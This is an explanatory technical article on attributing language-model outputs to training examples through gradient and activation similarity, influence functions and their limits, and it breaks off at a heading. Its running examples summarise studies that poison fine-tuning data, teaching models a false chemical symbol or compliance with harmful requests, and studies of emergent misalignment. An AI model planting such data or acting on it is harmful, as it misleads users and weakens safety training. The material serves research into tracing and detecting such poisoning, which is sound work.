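# Attributing generated text to training examples by gradient and activation similarity, and the limits of the method

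## What does it mean to say that a training example influenced a text?

Training data attribution means scoring a model's training examples by how much they contributed to one of its outputs. For a language model, the output is generated text, and the training examples are documents or question-and-answer pairs. Researchers use the scores to trace errors to their source, clean datasets and study how models generalise. Most methods for large models use the finished model, because retraining it to measure each example's effect would take too much compute. They run the query (the prompt and the generated text together) and each training example through the model, then compare the numbers each produces inside it.

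In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (trained further) three openly available chat models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. Of these, 900 were ordinary instructions and 100 were questions about silver whose answers gave the element as "Na", the symbol for sodium, instead of "Ag". The fine-tuned models repeated the error on 80 to 87 per cent of related test questions. When asked which element has atomic number 47, for example, a model answered "Na". An investigator who has only that answer and the 1,000 pairs wants a ranking that puts the responsible pairs at the top. The researchers also mixed 250 examples of compliance with harmful requests into 4,750 harmless examples, and the resulting models complied with nearly every harmful request in the test.

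Outside controlled experiments, nobody knows in advance which training examples are responsible for a behavior. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes such a case in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. During preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, OLMo began to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused.

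### Basic vocabulary

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models generate text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The loss on a text measures how badly these predictions fit the tokens that actually follow. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

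A token that the model assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one it assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of the loss on a text has one entry for each weight and points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction in many small steps, whose size depends on a setting called the learning rate. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

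The weights are arranged in a stack of layers. Each layer receives a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and passes a changed vector on to the next. These vectors, called activations, differ from text to text, while the weights stay fixed after training. The activations for a text are the model's representation of it, and the gradient describes how training on that text would change the weights.

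Comparing two texts by either quantity means comparing two vectors. Their dot product is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), it is 18 + 32 = 50. The dot product grows with the lengths of the vectors and with how closely their directions agree. Dividing it by the product of the lengths, here 5 × 10, gives the cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

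### Resemblance, statement and effect

People who report that a training example "influenced" a text may mean that the example resembles the text, that it contains the same statement, or that the text would have been different without it. The silver experiment shows how much these can differ. The collection that supplied the ordinary pairs includes a request to describe the structure of an atom, which is close in topic to a question about element 47 but played no part in the error. A planted pair that gives element 47 as Na contains the same statement as the text. Another planted pair, which describes the Roman denarius as minted from nearly pure Na, doesn't mention an atomic number but may well have helped to teach the model to write "Na" for silver.

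In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define attribution by resemblance alone. Their model, Steerling-8B, comes with a tool that returns the training texts most similar to an output. If $r$ maps a text to the model's internal representation of it, the attribution for a text $x$ is the $K$ training documents $D$ whose representations $r(D)$ are most similar to $r(x)$. They say that they do not seek causation and make no claim of training influence, because that would require estimating the effect of retraining.

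Even this modest definition requires the similarity to reflect the model's own representations. It does so automatically when one network supplies both the predictions and the vectors for comparison. Steerling-8B's search tool meets this condition only approximately, because a different model computed the vectors in its index, and a small extra network has to translate Steerling-8B's averaged activations into the index's space. Madsen and colleagues also describe the tool in terms that go beyond this definition. They introduce it with the question of which examples are "most influential", and they list among its uses an audit of whether a model draws on its fine-tuning data or falls back on pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Such an audit requires knowing what the model would have done without the data, which similarity cannot establish, though it can suggest where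 to look.

A reader can check, without running the model, whether an example contains the statement in the output. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes examples that entail a fact, meaning that the fact follows from them, from examples that influence the model's prediction of it. (The paper uses "attribution" only for entailment, which is narrower than the common use.) A web page that says Carleton College is in the United States, one of the paper's facts, entails that fact, but if many other pages also contain it, deleting this one may not change the prediction. Conversely, a page that never mentions the college can make "USA" a more likely completion by strengthening the model's general expectations about colleges or countries.

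A training example with the right label can even make a model less confident in that label. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found training images of a 7 that made it less confident that a particular test image was a 7. The classifier treated these training images as very different from the test image.

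### Leave-one-out retraining

The claim about effect is a counterfactual: it concerns a model that nobody trained. Koh and Liang put it as the question of how the model's predictions would change "if we did not have this training point". Leave-one-out retraining answers the question literally. One removes a single example $z$, trains again in the same way on everything else, and compares the loss on the query $q$ under the new weights $\theta_{-z}$ with the loss under the original weights $\theta$:

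$$\Delta(z) = L(q, \theta_{-z}) - L(q, \theta).$$

A positive difference means that removing $z$ made the query's text less likely, so $z$ had supported it. Because the two training sets differ only in $z$, researchers define an example's effect as this difference and treat gradient methods such as influence functions as estimates of it.

The definition still leaves choices open. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), the group behind the silver experiment, argue that a counterfactual has a definite answer only once we specify the behaviour to measure, the change to the data and the training process that follows. For example, we could remove an example or give it extra weight. In exact calculations on a simple image classifier, these two changes produced different rankings of the same examples. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either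 being wrong, because they measure different kinds of influence.

Their analysis also weakens the distinction between resemblance and effect. Suppose we freeze the whole model except for a final linear readout, ignore the training example's label, and take one small gradient step to raise the readout on that example. The readout on the query then changes by exactly the step size times the dot product of the two activation vectors. A similarity score therefore describes the effect of an intervention, though one that has little to do with how the model was trained.

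Leave-one-out retraining takes too much computation to be practical for language models. A dataset of $n$ examples requires $n$ retrained models, which for the silver pairs means 1,000 rounds of fine-tuning. The pretraining corpus of Chang and colleagues holds 365 million passages, and they point out that even one pretraining run takes a lot of computation. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), which studies models of up to 52 billion parameters, rejects repeated retraining for the same reason. Training also starts from random values and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. The effect of one example among thousands can easily be lost in that variation unless one averages many runs.

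Even with unlimited computing, leave-one-out effects can also miss influence that many examples share. If 100 training pairs all teach a model to write "Na" for silver, removing any one of them leaves 99, and the model will very probably still make the mistake. Each pair then has a leave-one-out effect near zero, although the 100 together caused the error. Most practical tests change many examples at once, both for this reason and to save computation.

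### Four yardsticks

Computing the similarity is enough to establish a claim of resemblance, but the other two claims need an outside test. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes reading the top-ranked examples and judging whether they look relevant as subjective and unreliable, because two images may look alike to a person without either having much effect on how a model treats the other. Researchers therefore rely on four quantitative measures.

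**Recall of planted or known sources** requires a list of right answers. In the silver experiment, if 90 of the 100 top-ranked pairs are planted, the method has found 90 per cent of the sources. When only the top of the list matters, researchers often report precision instead, which is the share of the top $k$ examples that are planted. For facts in ordinary text, Chang and colleagues used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with an average of 2.5 known supporting sentences per fact. Their recall at 10 is the share of facts for which at least one supporting sentence appears among the ten highest-scoring sentences. Web text has no such labels, so a second language model judged whether a passage supported the fact. A manual check found errors in 13 per cent of the passages it accepted and 11 per cent of those it rejected.

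When the sources are known, recall measures whether the retrieved examples contain the statement. Planted sources come closer to measuring whether the examples affected the output. Models fine-tuned on clean data never made the silver error, so the planted examples as a group must have caused it. But the test gives equal credit for every planted pair retrieved, whether or not that pair contributed to the error. A method can also score well by recognising odd-looking examples, even if it ignores how the model learned.

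**The linear datamodelling score (LDS)**, defined by Park and colleagues, tests the claim about effect on random subsets of the training data. The evaluator draws subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, each containing the same fraction of the training set, and adds up the attribution scores of each subset's members to predict the output on a query. The evaluator then trains a model on each subset and records its actual output on the query. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the outputs, which compares only their order. It is 1 if the orders agree and −1 if one reverses the other. For example, if the scores predict that "Na" will be most likely after training on subset A, then B, then C, and the retrained models give the order B, A, C, the LDS is 0.5. Real evaluations use far more subsets, and Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 trained models are needed. Deng, Li and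 colleagues (2024) include trained models with the benchmark in *dattri*, a software library for attribution, so that others don't have to train their own.

The LDS has become a standard test, but randomness in training lowers the correlation it measures. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the ratio $\lambda$ of the variance in outputs due to this randomness to the variance due to the choice of subset. For an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the ratio was 3.43 at the median query. The paper shows that when outputs are averaged over $R$ retrainings per subset, randomness multiplies the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. At a ratio of 3.43, even perfect attribution scores would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. For the small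 language model GPT-2, the ratio was 0.39, and the corresponding maximums are 0.85 and 0.96. The LDS remains confined to small models and datasets largely because it needs several retrainings per subset.

Adding up scores also assumes that examples act independently. If any 50 of the silver pairs were enough to teach the error in full, no sum of scores could represent that threshold. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a nonlinear predictor of retraining outcomes that achieved a correlation of 0.738 when used directly, but an LDS of 0.386 when reduced to one score per group of training examples. A low LDS can therefore result from the assumption that scores add up, as well as from bad scores.

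**The tail-patch score** replaces retraining with a single training step. Chang and colleagues devised it because full retraining tests were not feasible for pretraining. They start from the final checkpoint, take one step on one retrieved example with the original training settings, and measure the change in the probability of the target text. If a step on the denarius pair raises the probability of "Na" from 0.40 to 0.42, the score for that pair is 0.02. The reported figure averages this change over the ten highest-scoring examples for each query, then over all queries. The score measures the effect of training on an example once more at the end, which can differ from the effect of never having trained on it. If a model has already fully learned an example, another step on it may not raise the probability of the text, even if the model could not have produced the text without having trained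 on that example.

**Removal followed by retraining** deletes the top-scoring examples together and trains a new model on the rest. In the silver case, this would mean deleting the 100 highest-scoring pairs, fine-tuning again and checking whether the model now answers "Ag" for element 47. This tests the effect of the whole group directly, without assuming that individual effects add up, but it does not show which examples in the group mattered.

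Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used the test to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful material makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Each training set contained 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice on a single subject, such as careers. Because every example was bad, a method had to find the advice that did the most damage, not just tell bad advice from good. For each removal, they trained 12 models, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data, and had another language model grade the answers to 44 test questions. They also removed the same number of examples at random, because a smaller dataset can change a model's behaviour whichever examples are missing.

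## Why would the dot product of two gradients measure influence?

Training changes a model only by moving its weights. We can therefore estimate how a training example affected the loss on a query, without retraining the model, from how far the example moved each weight and how strongly the loss depends on that weight. The dot product of the two gradients combines these quantities. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020; often cited as Pruthi and colleagues) introduced TracIn, a method based on this idea.

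### One training step

Suppose that the weights at step $t$ of training are $\theta_t$ and that the step uses a single example $z$. Plain gradient descent moves the weights a short way against the gradient of the loss on $z$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. When the weights move only slightly, the loss on the query $q$ changes by roughly the distance each weight moved times the slope of the loss in that weight, added up over all the weights. That sum is a dot product, and mathematicians call the approximation a first-order expansion:

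$$L(q, \theta_{t+1}) \approx L(q, \theta_t) + \nabla L(q, \theta_t) \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t).$$

Substituting the training step for $\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ gives the fall in the query's loss:

$$L(q, \theta_t) - L(q, \theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t \, \nabla L(q, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that helps the model predict $z$ also helps it predict the query. If they are at right angles, the step leaves the query's loss almost unchanged.

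We can check the formula by hand on a model with two weights. Its prediction for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, its loss is half the squared difference between prediction and target, and both weights start at 0. The training example has input (1, 1) and target 1, and the query has input (1, 0) and target 1. For this loss, the gradient is the prediction minus the target, multiplied by the input. The gradient is therefore (−1, −1) for the training example and (−1, 0) for the query, and their dot product is 1.

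At a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that the query's loss will fall by 0.1. The step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1), the prediction for the query rises from 0 to 0.1, and the loss goes from 0.5 to 0.405, a true fall of 0.095. At a learning rate of 1, the predicted fall is 1, which is impossible because the loss started at only 0.5. The true fall is 0.5. For a learning rate $\eta$, the predicted fall in this example is $\eta$ and the true fall is $\eta - \eta^2/2$. The error is therefore $\eta^2/2$, so a step ten times as large makes the error a hundred times as large.

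A negative score means training on the example made the query's text less likely. If the query's target were −1 instead of 1, its gradient would be (1, 0) and the dot product would be −1. The same step at a rate of 0.1 would then raise the query's loss from 0.5 to 0.605. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. They preferred these words to Koh and Liang's "helpful" and "harmful", which become confusing when the query is wrong. If the query is a model's text that gives "Na" for silver, we would expect the planted pairs to be proponents and a correct pair that gives "Ag" to be an opponent.

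Opponents can be informative. Garima and colleagues trained a classifier to sort Wikipedia entries into categories and looked for opponents of the entry on Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain. The correct category was "office holder". After setting aside training examples that the classifier got wrong, they found that the top three opponents were a Polish poet who was also a politician, an American pop singer who was also a politician, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. All three had the label "artist", so training on them linked political vocabulary to "artist" instead of "office holder".

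### Adding up the steps

Training takes many steps, and an example may appear in several. Garima and colleagues first define an ideal score for $z$, which is the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that used $z$. If each step uses one example, the ideal scores of the whole training set add up exactly to the difference between the query's loss at the start of training and its loss at the end. Replacing each true fall with its first-order estimate gives TracIn:

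$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t \,:\, z_t = z} \eta_t \, \nabla L(q, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

In practice, each training step averages the gradients of many examples, and there is no obvious way to divide the resulting fall in loss among them. The first-order estimate of that fall is a sum with one term per example, so each example in a batch of $b$ gets its own dot product, multiplied by the learning rate and divided by $b$.

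In the two-weight model, a second step on the same example starts from (0.1, 0.1). The gradients are now (−0.8, −0.8) for the example and (−0.9, 0) for the query, and the predicted fall in the query's loss is 0.072 instead of 0.1. If the second step had used an identical copy of the example, the copy would have received a lower score only because it came later. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, note that the scores of identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude for this reason. If training continues on this example alone, the weights approach (0.5, 0.5), where the model predicts the example's target perfectly. The estimates for all the steps add up to 0.389, while the query's loss actually falls by 0.375, from 0.5 to 0.125.

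TracIn therefore measures something different from leave-one-out retraining. It divides up a change that took place during one training run among the training examples, whereas leave-one-out retraining compares that run with another. Garima and colleagues consider TracIn's measure the better one when the training set contains near copies. TracIn credits each of the 100 silver pairs for the effect of its own steps, however many other pairs lead the model to the same error. Pairs that came early, when the model still had most to learn, would tend to receive more credit.

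### Replacing steps with checkpoints

To compute the sum exactly, one would have to replay the whole training run and calculate gradients at every step. Garima and colleagues instead use $k$ checkpoints, saved at steps $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(q, \theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_{t_i}).$$

This version assumes that training visits every example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It approximates the weights at the time of each visit with the weights at the next checkpoint. Identical copies of an example now receive identical scores, because the formula doesn't depend on the order of the data. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement in one sense, since another training run would use a different order.

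One can compute the formula for any text $z$, whether or not training used it, and can read the result as an estimate of what would have happened if training had visited $z$ at each checkpoint. A high score is therefore no evidence that a text was in the training set.

The choice of checkpoints affects the result. Garima and colleagues recommend taking them from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates at the beginning of training, and after convergence the gradients are tiny and add little. They also used different checkpoints of one classifier to look for mislabelled images in CIFAR-10. They found relatively more mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more trucks with the 150th, probably because the classifier learned to recognise different classes at different times.

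### Grad-Dot

Every additional checkpoint requires another stored copy of the weights and another gradient for each training example. As Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, point out, researchers often use only the last one. The learning rate is then the same for every example and cannot affect the ranking, so it drops out:

$$\text{Grad-Dot}(z, q) = \nabla L(q, \theta_T) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_T).$$

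A variant called Grad-Cos uses the cosine similarity of the same two gradients.

Grad-Dot multiplied by a learning rate predicts what one more step of plain gradient descent on $z$ would do to the finished model. The tail-patch score measures nearly the same thing by taking the step. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) derived a similar dot product by defining two inputs as similar if a training step that changes the model's output for one also changes its output for the other. Their version uses gradients of the output instead of the loss. They argue that once a model has converged on data with noisy labels, the remaining loss gradient comes from label errors the model could not fit and points in random directions.

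Using only the last checkpoint hides the effect of examples that the model has finished learning. In the two-weight model, the training example's gradient is zero at (0.5, 0.5), so Grad-Dot gives the example a score of zero, although training on it caused the entire fall in the query's loss. Silver pairs that a fine-tuned model reproduces with near certainty will have small gradients for the same reason. Hammoudeh and Lowd compare such methods to reading only the end of a book. Garima and colleagues warn that scores from the final model alone can be noisy. In their experiment on handwritten digits, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than those from the last checkpoint did.

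### Influence functions

Influence functions ignore the path of training and ask where it would have ended if one example had counted slightly more. Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning from robust statistics, where they date from the 1970s. The derivation starts from trained weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ examples. Now give the example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead. The minimum shifts by some amount $\delta$, and at the new minimum the gradient is again zero:

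$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \delta) = 0.$$

If $\epsilon$ is tiny, so is $\delta$. The gradient of $R$ was zero at the old minimum, so a short distance away it is approximately $H\delta$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of $R$ and describes its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Dropping the smaller terms leaves $H\delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$, which gives

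$$\delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. Applying the same first-order expansion to the query as before, we get an estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

$$L(q, \theta_{-z}) - L(q, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The right-hand side is a gradient dot product with the inverse curvature in the middle. (The symbol $\top$ turns the first gradient into a row, so the product is a single number.) If we replace $H$ with the identity matrix, whose inverse leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes Grad-Dot divided by $n$, and the ranking is the same as Grad-Dot's.

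In their paper on the *dattri* library, Deng and colleagues accordingly describe TracIn as assuming that the Hessian is the identity. The algebra is right, but TracIn's derivation doesn't make this assumption, because it estimates the effect of training steps rather than the position of a minimum. Isonuma and Titov relate the two scores through unlearning, which means deliberately raising a trained model's loss on some of its training data. The query's loss changes in proportion to Grad-Dot after one plain gradient step of unlearning, and in proportion to the influence function after one step of Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse curvature.

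### What the inverse curvature does

Suppose we train a two-weight linear model on 100 examples, 90 with the input (1, 0) and 10 with the input (0, 1). Each weight ends up as the average target of its own group. We pick one example from each group whose target is 1 above the model's prediction, and a query with input (1, 1) whose target is also 1 above. The examples' gradients are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the query's is (−1, −1), and Grad-Dot gives both examples a score of 1. But removing one of these examples shifts an average of 90 targets much less than an average of 10 targets. The query's loss rises by 0.011 if we retrain without the example from the large group, and by 0.117 if we retrain without the one from the small group.

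The Hessian of this model has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse multiplies the first entry of a gradient by about 1.1 and the second by 10, so the influence function gives predicted rises of 0.011 and 0.1. Koh and Liang describe the inverse curvature as a measure of the other training points' "resistance". In directions where many examples already determine the weights, moving the weights would raise the loss on all those examples, so a single example can shift them very little. Regularities that run through most of a language model's corpus, such as basic grammar, probably lie in these directions.

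Without this correction, scores can have the wrong sign, as happened with Koh and Liang's classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images cannot be negative. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse curvature, the sign of every score therefore depended only on the labels. For a test image of a 7, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, although many of the 7s were harmful.

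Curvature also determines how much of an example's effect survives later training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from a formula by Hara and colleagues for the effect of leaving $z$ out of a single step $s$ in a run of $T$ steps. It estimates the resulting change in the query's final loss as

$$\eta_s \, \nabla L(q, \theta_T)^{\top} \left[\, \prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s),$$

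where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the curvature at step $t$. Each factor in the brackets shows what one later step does to the displacement that $z$ caused. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step shrinks the displacement by 9 per cent in a direction with curvature 0.9 and by 1 per cent in a direction with curvature 0.1. After 100 steps, less than 0.01 per cent of it remains in the direction of high curvature, against 37 per cent in the other.

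TracIn has no such factors, so it counts each step's immediate effect on the query's loss, even if later steps undid it. In the formula, if the learning rate and the curvature stay constant and every step includes $z$, the surviving effects of a long run add up to $H^{-1}$ times the gradient of $z$, as in the influence function.

### Curvature in large models

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with seven billion weights it has 49 quintillion entries and is far too large to store or invert.

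The derivation also requires a single minimum with the loss curving upwards in every direction, and neural networks don't have one. Even the model above, trained on one example, doesn't have one. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit that example perfectly, so the Hessian has no inverse, and training arrived at (0.5, 0.5) only because it started from (0, 0). Developers also usually stop training a large model before it reaches a minimum, at a point where the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

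Anthropic's *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) therefore replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ is the curvature the loss would have if the model's outputs changed linearly with its weights, and it is never negative in any direction. The damping term $\lambda I$ adds the same amount of curvature in every direction, which guarantees that the sum has an inverse. If $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature in $G$, the sum is nearly a multiple of the identity, and the ranking approaches that of Grad-Dot.

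With these changes, the score estimates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit $z$ slightly better while keeping its weights, and its outputs on the training data, close to what they were. It no longer estimates the result of retraining from scratch. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines five assumptions behind influence functions and finds ways to deal with most of them. The exception is that the weights diverge from those of the original run after a change to the data. Because of this, influence functions predict less accurately as training continues, even when nothing about the training is random.

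To approximate $G$, Grosse and colleagues use a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It works in stages:

1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own, smaller curvature matrix.
2. Within a layer, use the fact that the gradient at each token is a product of two vectors, one with an entry per input of the layer and one with an entry per output. Treat the two vectors as statistically independent, and estimate a separate matrix of average products for each. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two of a million entries each.
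3. Calculate from these two matrices a set of perpendicular directions (eigenvectors) in the space of the layer's weights.
4. Measure the curvature along each direction afresh, using gradients added up over whole texts. This corrects some of the error that the assumption of independence introduced.
5. To apply the inverse, split a gradient into its components along these directions and divide each by its curvature plus $\lambda$.

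The gradients for this procedure come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, not from the tokens that follow in the training text. Grosse and colleagues fit the approximation once per model. For each query, they multiply the query's gradient by the inverse curvature and take the dot product of the result with each training gradient, so scoring a further example takes no more computation than it does with Grad-Dot. In their tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the usual iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. The iterative method can take thousands of steps per query, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

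Most of the compute then goes to the training gradients. Computing them for an entire corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. As one shortcut, Grosse and colleagues scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute, but it excludes examples that are related to the query by meaning alone. Alternatively, they compressed the query gradients until hundreds fitted in memory, so that a single pass over the training data could serve all of them. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) avoids a separate pass by recording compressed gradients and curvature statistics during training. For Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, this added 2.6 per cent to the time for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

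### Assumptions that language-model training breaks

TracIn's derivation assumes small steps, plain gradient descent and one example per step. The checkpoint version also assumes that each example is used once between checkpoints. Language-model training breaks most of these assumptions, and the consequences differ greatly depending on which one is broken.

Of the ways real training departs from the simple case, using batches does the least harm to the estimate. Hammoudeh and Lowd call single-example steps unrealistic, since modern batches can hold hundreds of thousands of examples or more. But if the steps are small and training uses plain gradient descent, dividing each example's dot product by the batch size gives its share of the step's effect on the loss.

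The assumption about visits suits training that passes over a small dataset many times, with a checkpoint after each pass. Pretraining usually covers most of its corpus only once or a few times, so a document the model saw once, near the end, still receives credit at every earlier checkpoint.

Whether a step is small enough depends on the curvature as well as the learning rate, so no single threshold applies to all models. Garima and colleagues suggest checking this directly by comparing the estimate with the actual fall in the query's loss at a step. For methods that follow an example's effect to the end of training, Deng, Hu and colleagues find that the error depends on the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, because each later step adds its own error.

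The most important assumption is that the model is trained with plain gradient descent. Developers train almost all modern language models with AdamW, an optimiser that differs from plain gradient descent in two important ways. First, it uses momentum, so each step follows a running average of recent gradients, and an example keeps affecting the weight updates for many steps after the one that used it. Second, it divides each weight's movement by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps.

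This scaling can reverse a ranking. Suppose recent gradients have had a typical size of 4 for one weight and 0.25 for another. Two training examples have gradients (−2, 0) and (0, −0.5), and the query's gradient is (−1, −1). Grad-Dot gives the examples scores of 2 and 0.5. The optimiser's scaling changes their gradients to (−0.5, 0) and (0, −2), which makes the scores 0.5 and 2.

The scaling also makes it harder to divide credit among the examples in a batch. Under plain gradient descent, each example contributes separately to the weight update, so removing one subtracts only its own contribution. In AdamW, the example's gradient also enters the divisor, where it is squared, so removing the example changes how far the rest of the batch moves the weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues identify this as where the standard derivation fails.

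Garima and colleagues wrote that the formula for a single step would have to change for optimisers such as Adam, AdamW's predecessor, but they expected the checkpoint version to keep its form. Later work suggests that the checkpoint version should change too. *LESS*, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, replaces the training example's gradient with the step that Adam would take on it. According to *OptiSelect* (2026), which studies how optimisers affect data selection, this correction consistently selects better data for models trained with Adam than the uncorrected score does. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) found that scores computed as if training had used plain gradient descent did not recover examples' true contributions under Adam.

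The exact correction depends on the optimiser's running averages when it used the example, so *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution in large models, computes the correction during training. An investigator with only the finished weights cannot reconstruct those averages.

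## How do activations enter the score?

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply each incoming activation by a weight matrix. At a single token, the gradient for that matrix is the outer product of the incoming activation and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients therefore compares activations as well as output gradients. RepSim compares only the activations, while RepT combines activations with gradients in a different way.

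### One layer at one token

Suppose a linear layer with weights $W$ turns an input activation $a$ into an output $s = Wa$, so that $s_i = \sum_j W_{ij} a_j$. Let $d$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. This is an activation gradient, and its entry $d_i$ is the slope of the loss in $s_i$. If we raise the single weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount $\epsilon$, the output $s_i$ rises by $\epsilon a_j$ and the other outputs stay the same. The loss then changes by about $\epsilon\, d_i a_j$, which gives

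$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = d_i a_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_W L = d\,a^{\top}.$$

Mathematicians call this table of products an outer product. The standard derivation appears in textbooks such as *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024).

The model computes $a$ in the forward pass, from the current token and the text before it. Backpropagation computes $d$ from the loss, so $d$ also depends on the tokens that follow. Roughly, $a$ describes the context, and $-d$ describes the correction that would make the continuation more likely.

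Let $a$ and $d$ now belong to the query and $a'$ and $d'$ to a training example. To find the dot product of their gradients, we multiply matching entries and add:

$$\sum_{i,j} (d_i a_j)(d'_i a'_j) = (a \cdot a')\,(d \cdot d').$$

The length of an outer product is the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the cosine similarity equals the cosine between the activations times the cosine between the output gradients.

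Following one training step shows why the two factors multiply. A step on the training token changes the weights by $-\eta\, d' a'^{\top}$. When the query's activation $a$ next enters the layer, the output differs by

$$-\eta\, d' a'^{\top} a = -\eta\,(a \cdot a')\, d'.$$

A training step on the example changes the query's loss by about $-\eta\,(a \cdot a')(d \cdot d')$. The similarity of the activations, $a \cdot a'$, determines how much of the update carries over to the query, and the similarity of the output gradients, $d \cdot d'$, determines whether it helps. An example scores high only if it gives the layer an input similar to the query's and its gradient pushes the layer's output in a similar direction.

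Suppose a query has the activation $a = (1, 0)$ and the output gradient $d = (0, 2)$, and two training examples both have the activation $(1, 1)$. The first example has the output gradient $(0, 1)$. Its activation has a dot product of 1 with the query's, and its gradient has a dot product of 2 with the query's, so its score is $1 \times 2 = 2$. The second example has the output gradient $(1, 0)$, which is at right angles to the query's, so its score is 0.

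We can confirm this from the weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on example one lowers both weights in the second row of $W$ by 0.1. The query's output moves by $(0, -0.1)$, and its loss falls by about 0.2. A step on example two lowers the weights in the first row instead. The query's output moves just as far, by $(-0.1, 0)$, but to first order its loss does not depend on that entry.

The product can also be negative, as in the silver experiment. In a language model's last linear layer, the outputs are scores for every possible next token. Each token's entry in $d$ is the probability the model gives that token, with 1 subtracted if the token comes next in the text. Suppose that in some context the model gives "Na" a probability of 0.6 and "Ag" 0.4. The entries for "Na" and "Ag" are then $(-0.4, 0.4)$ for a text that continues with "Na" and $(0.6, -0.6)$ for one that continues with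 "Ag". Suppose also that all the activations are identical with length 1, so that only the output gradients can make the scores differ. If the query continues with "Na", a planted pair scores 0.32 and is a proponent, while a correct pair scores −0.48 and is an opponent.

### Whole texts

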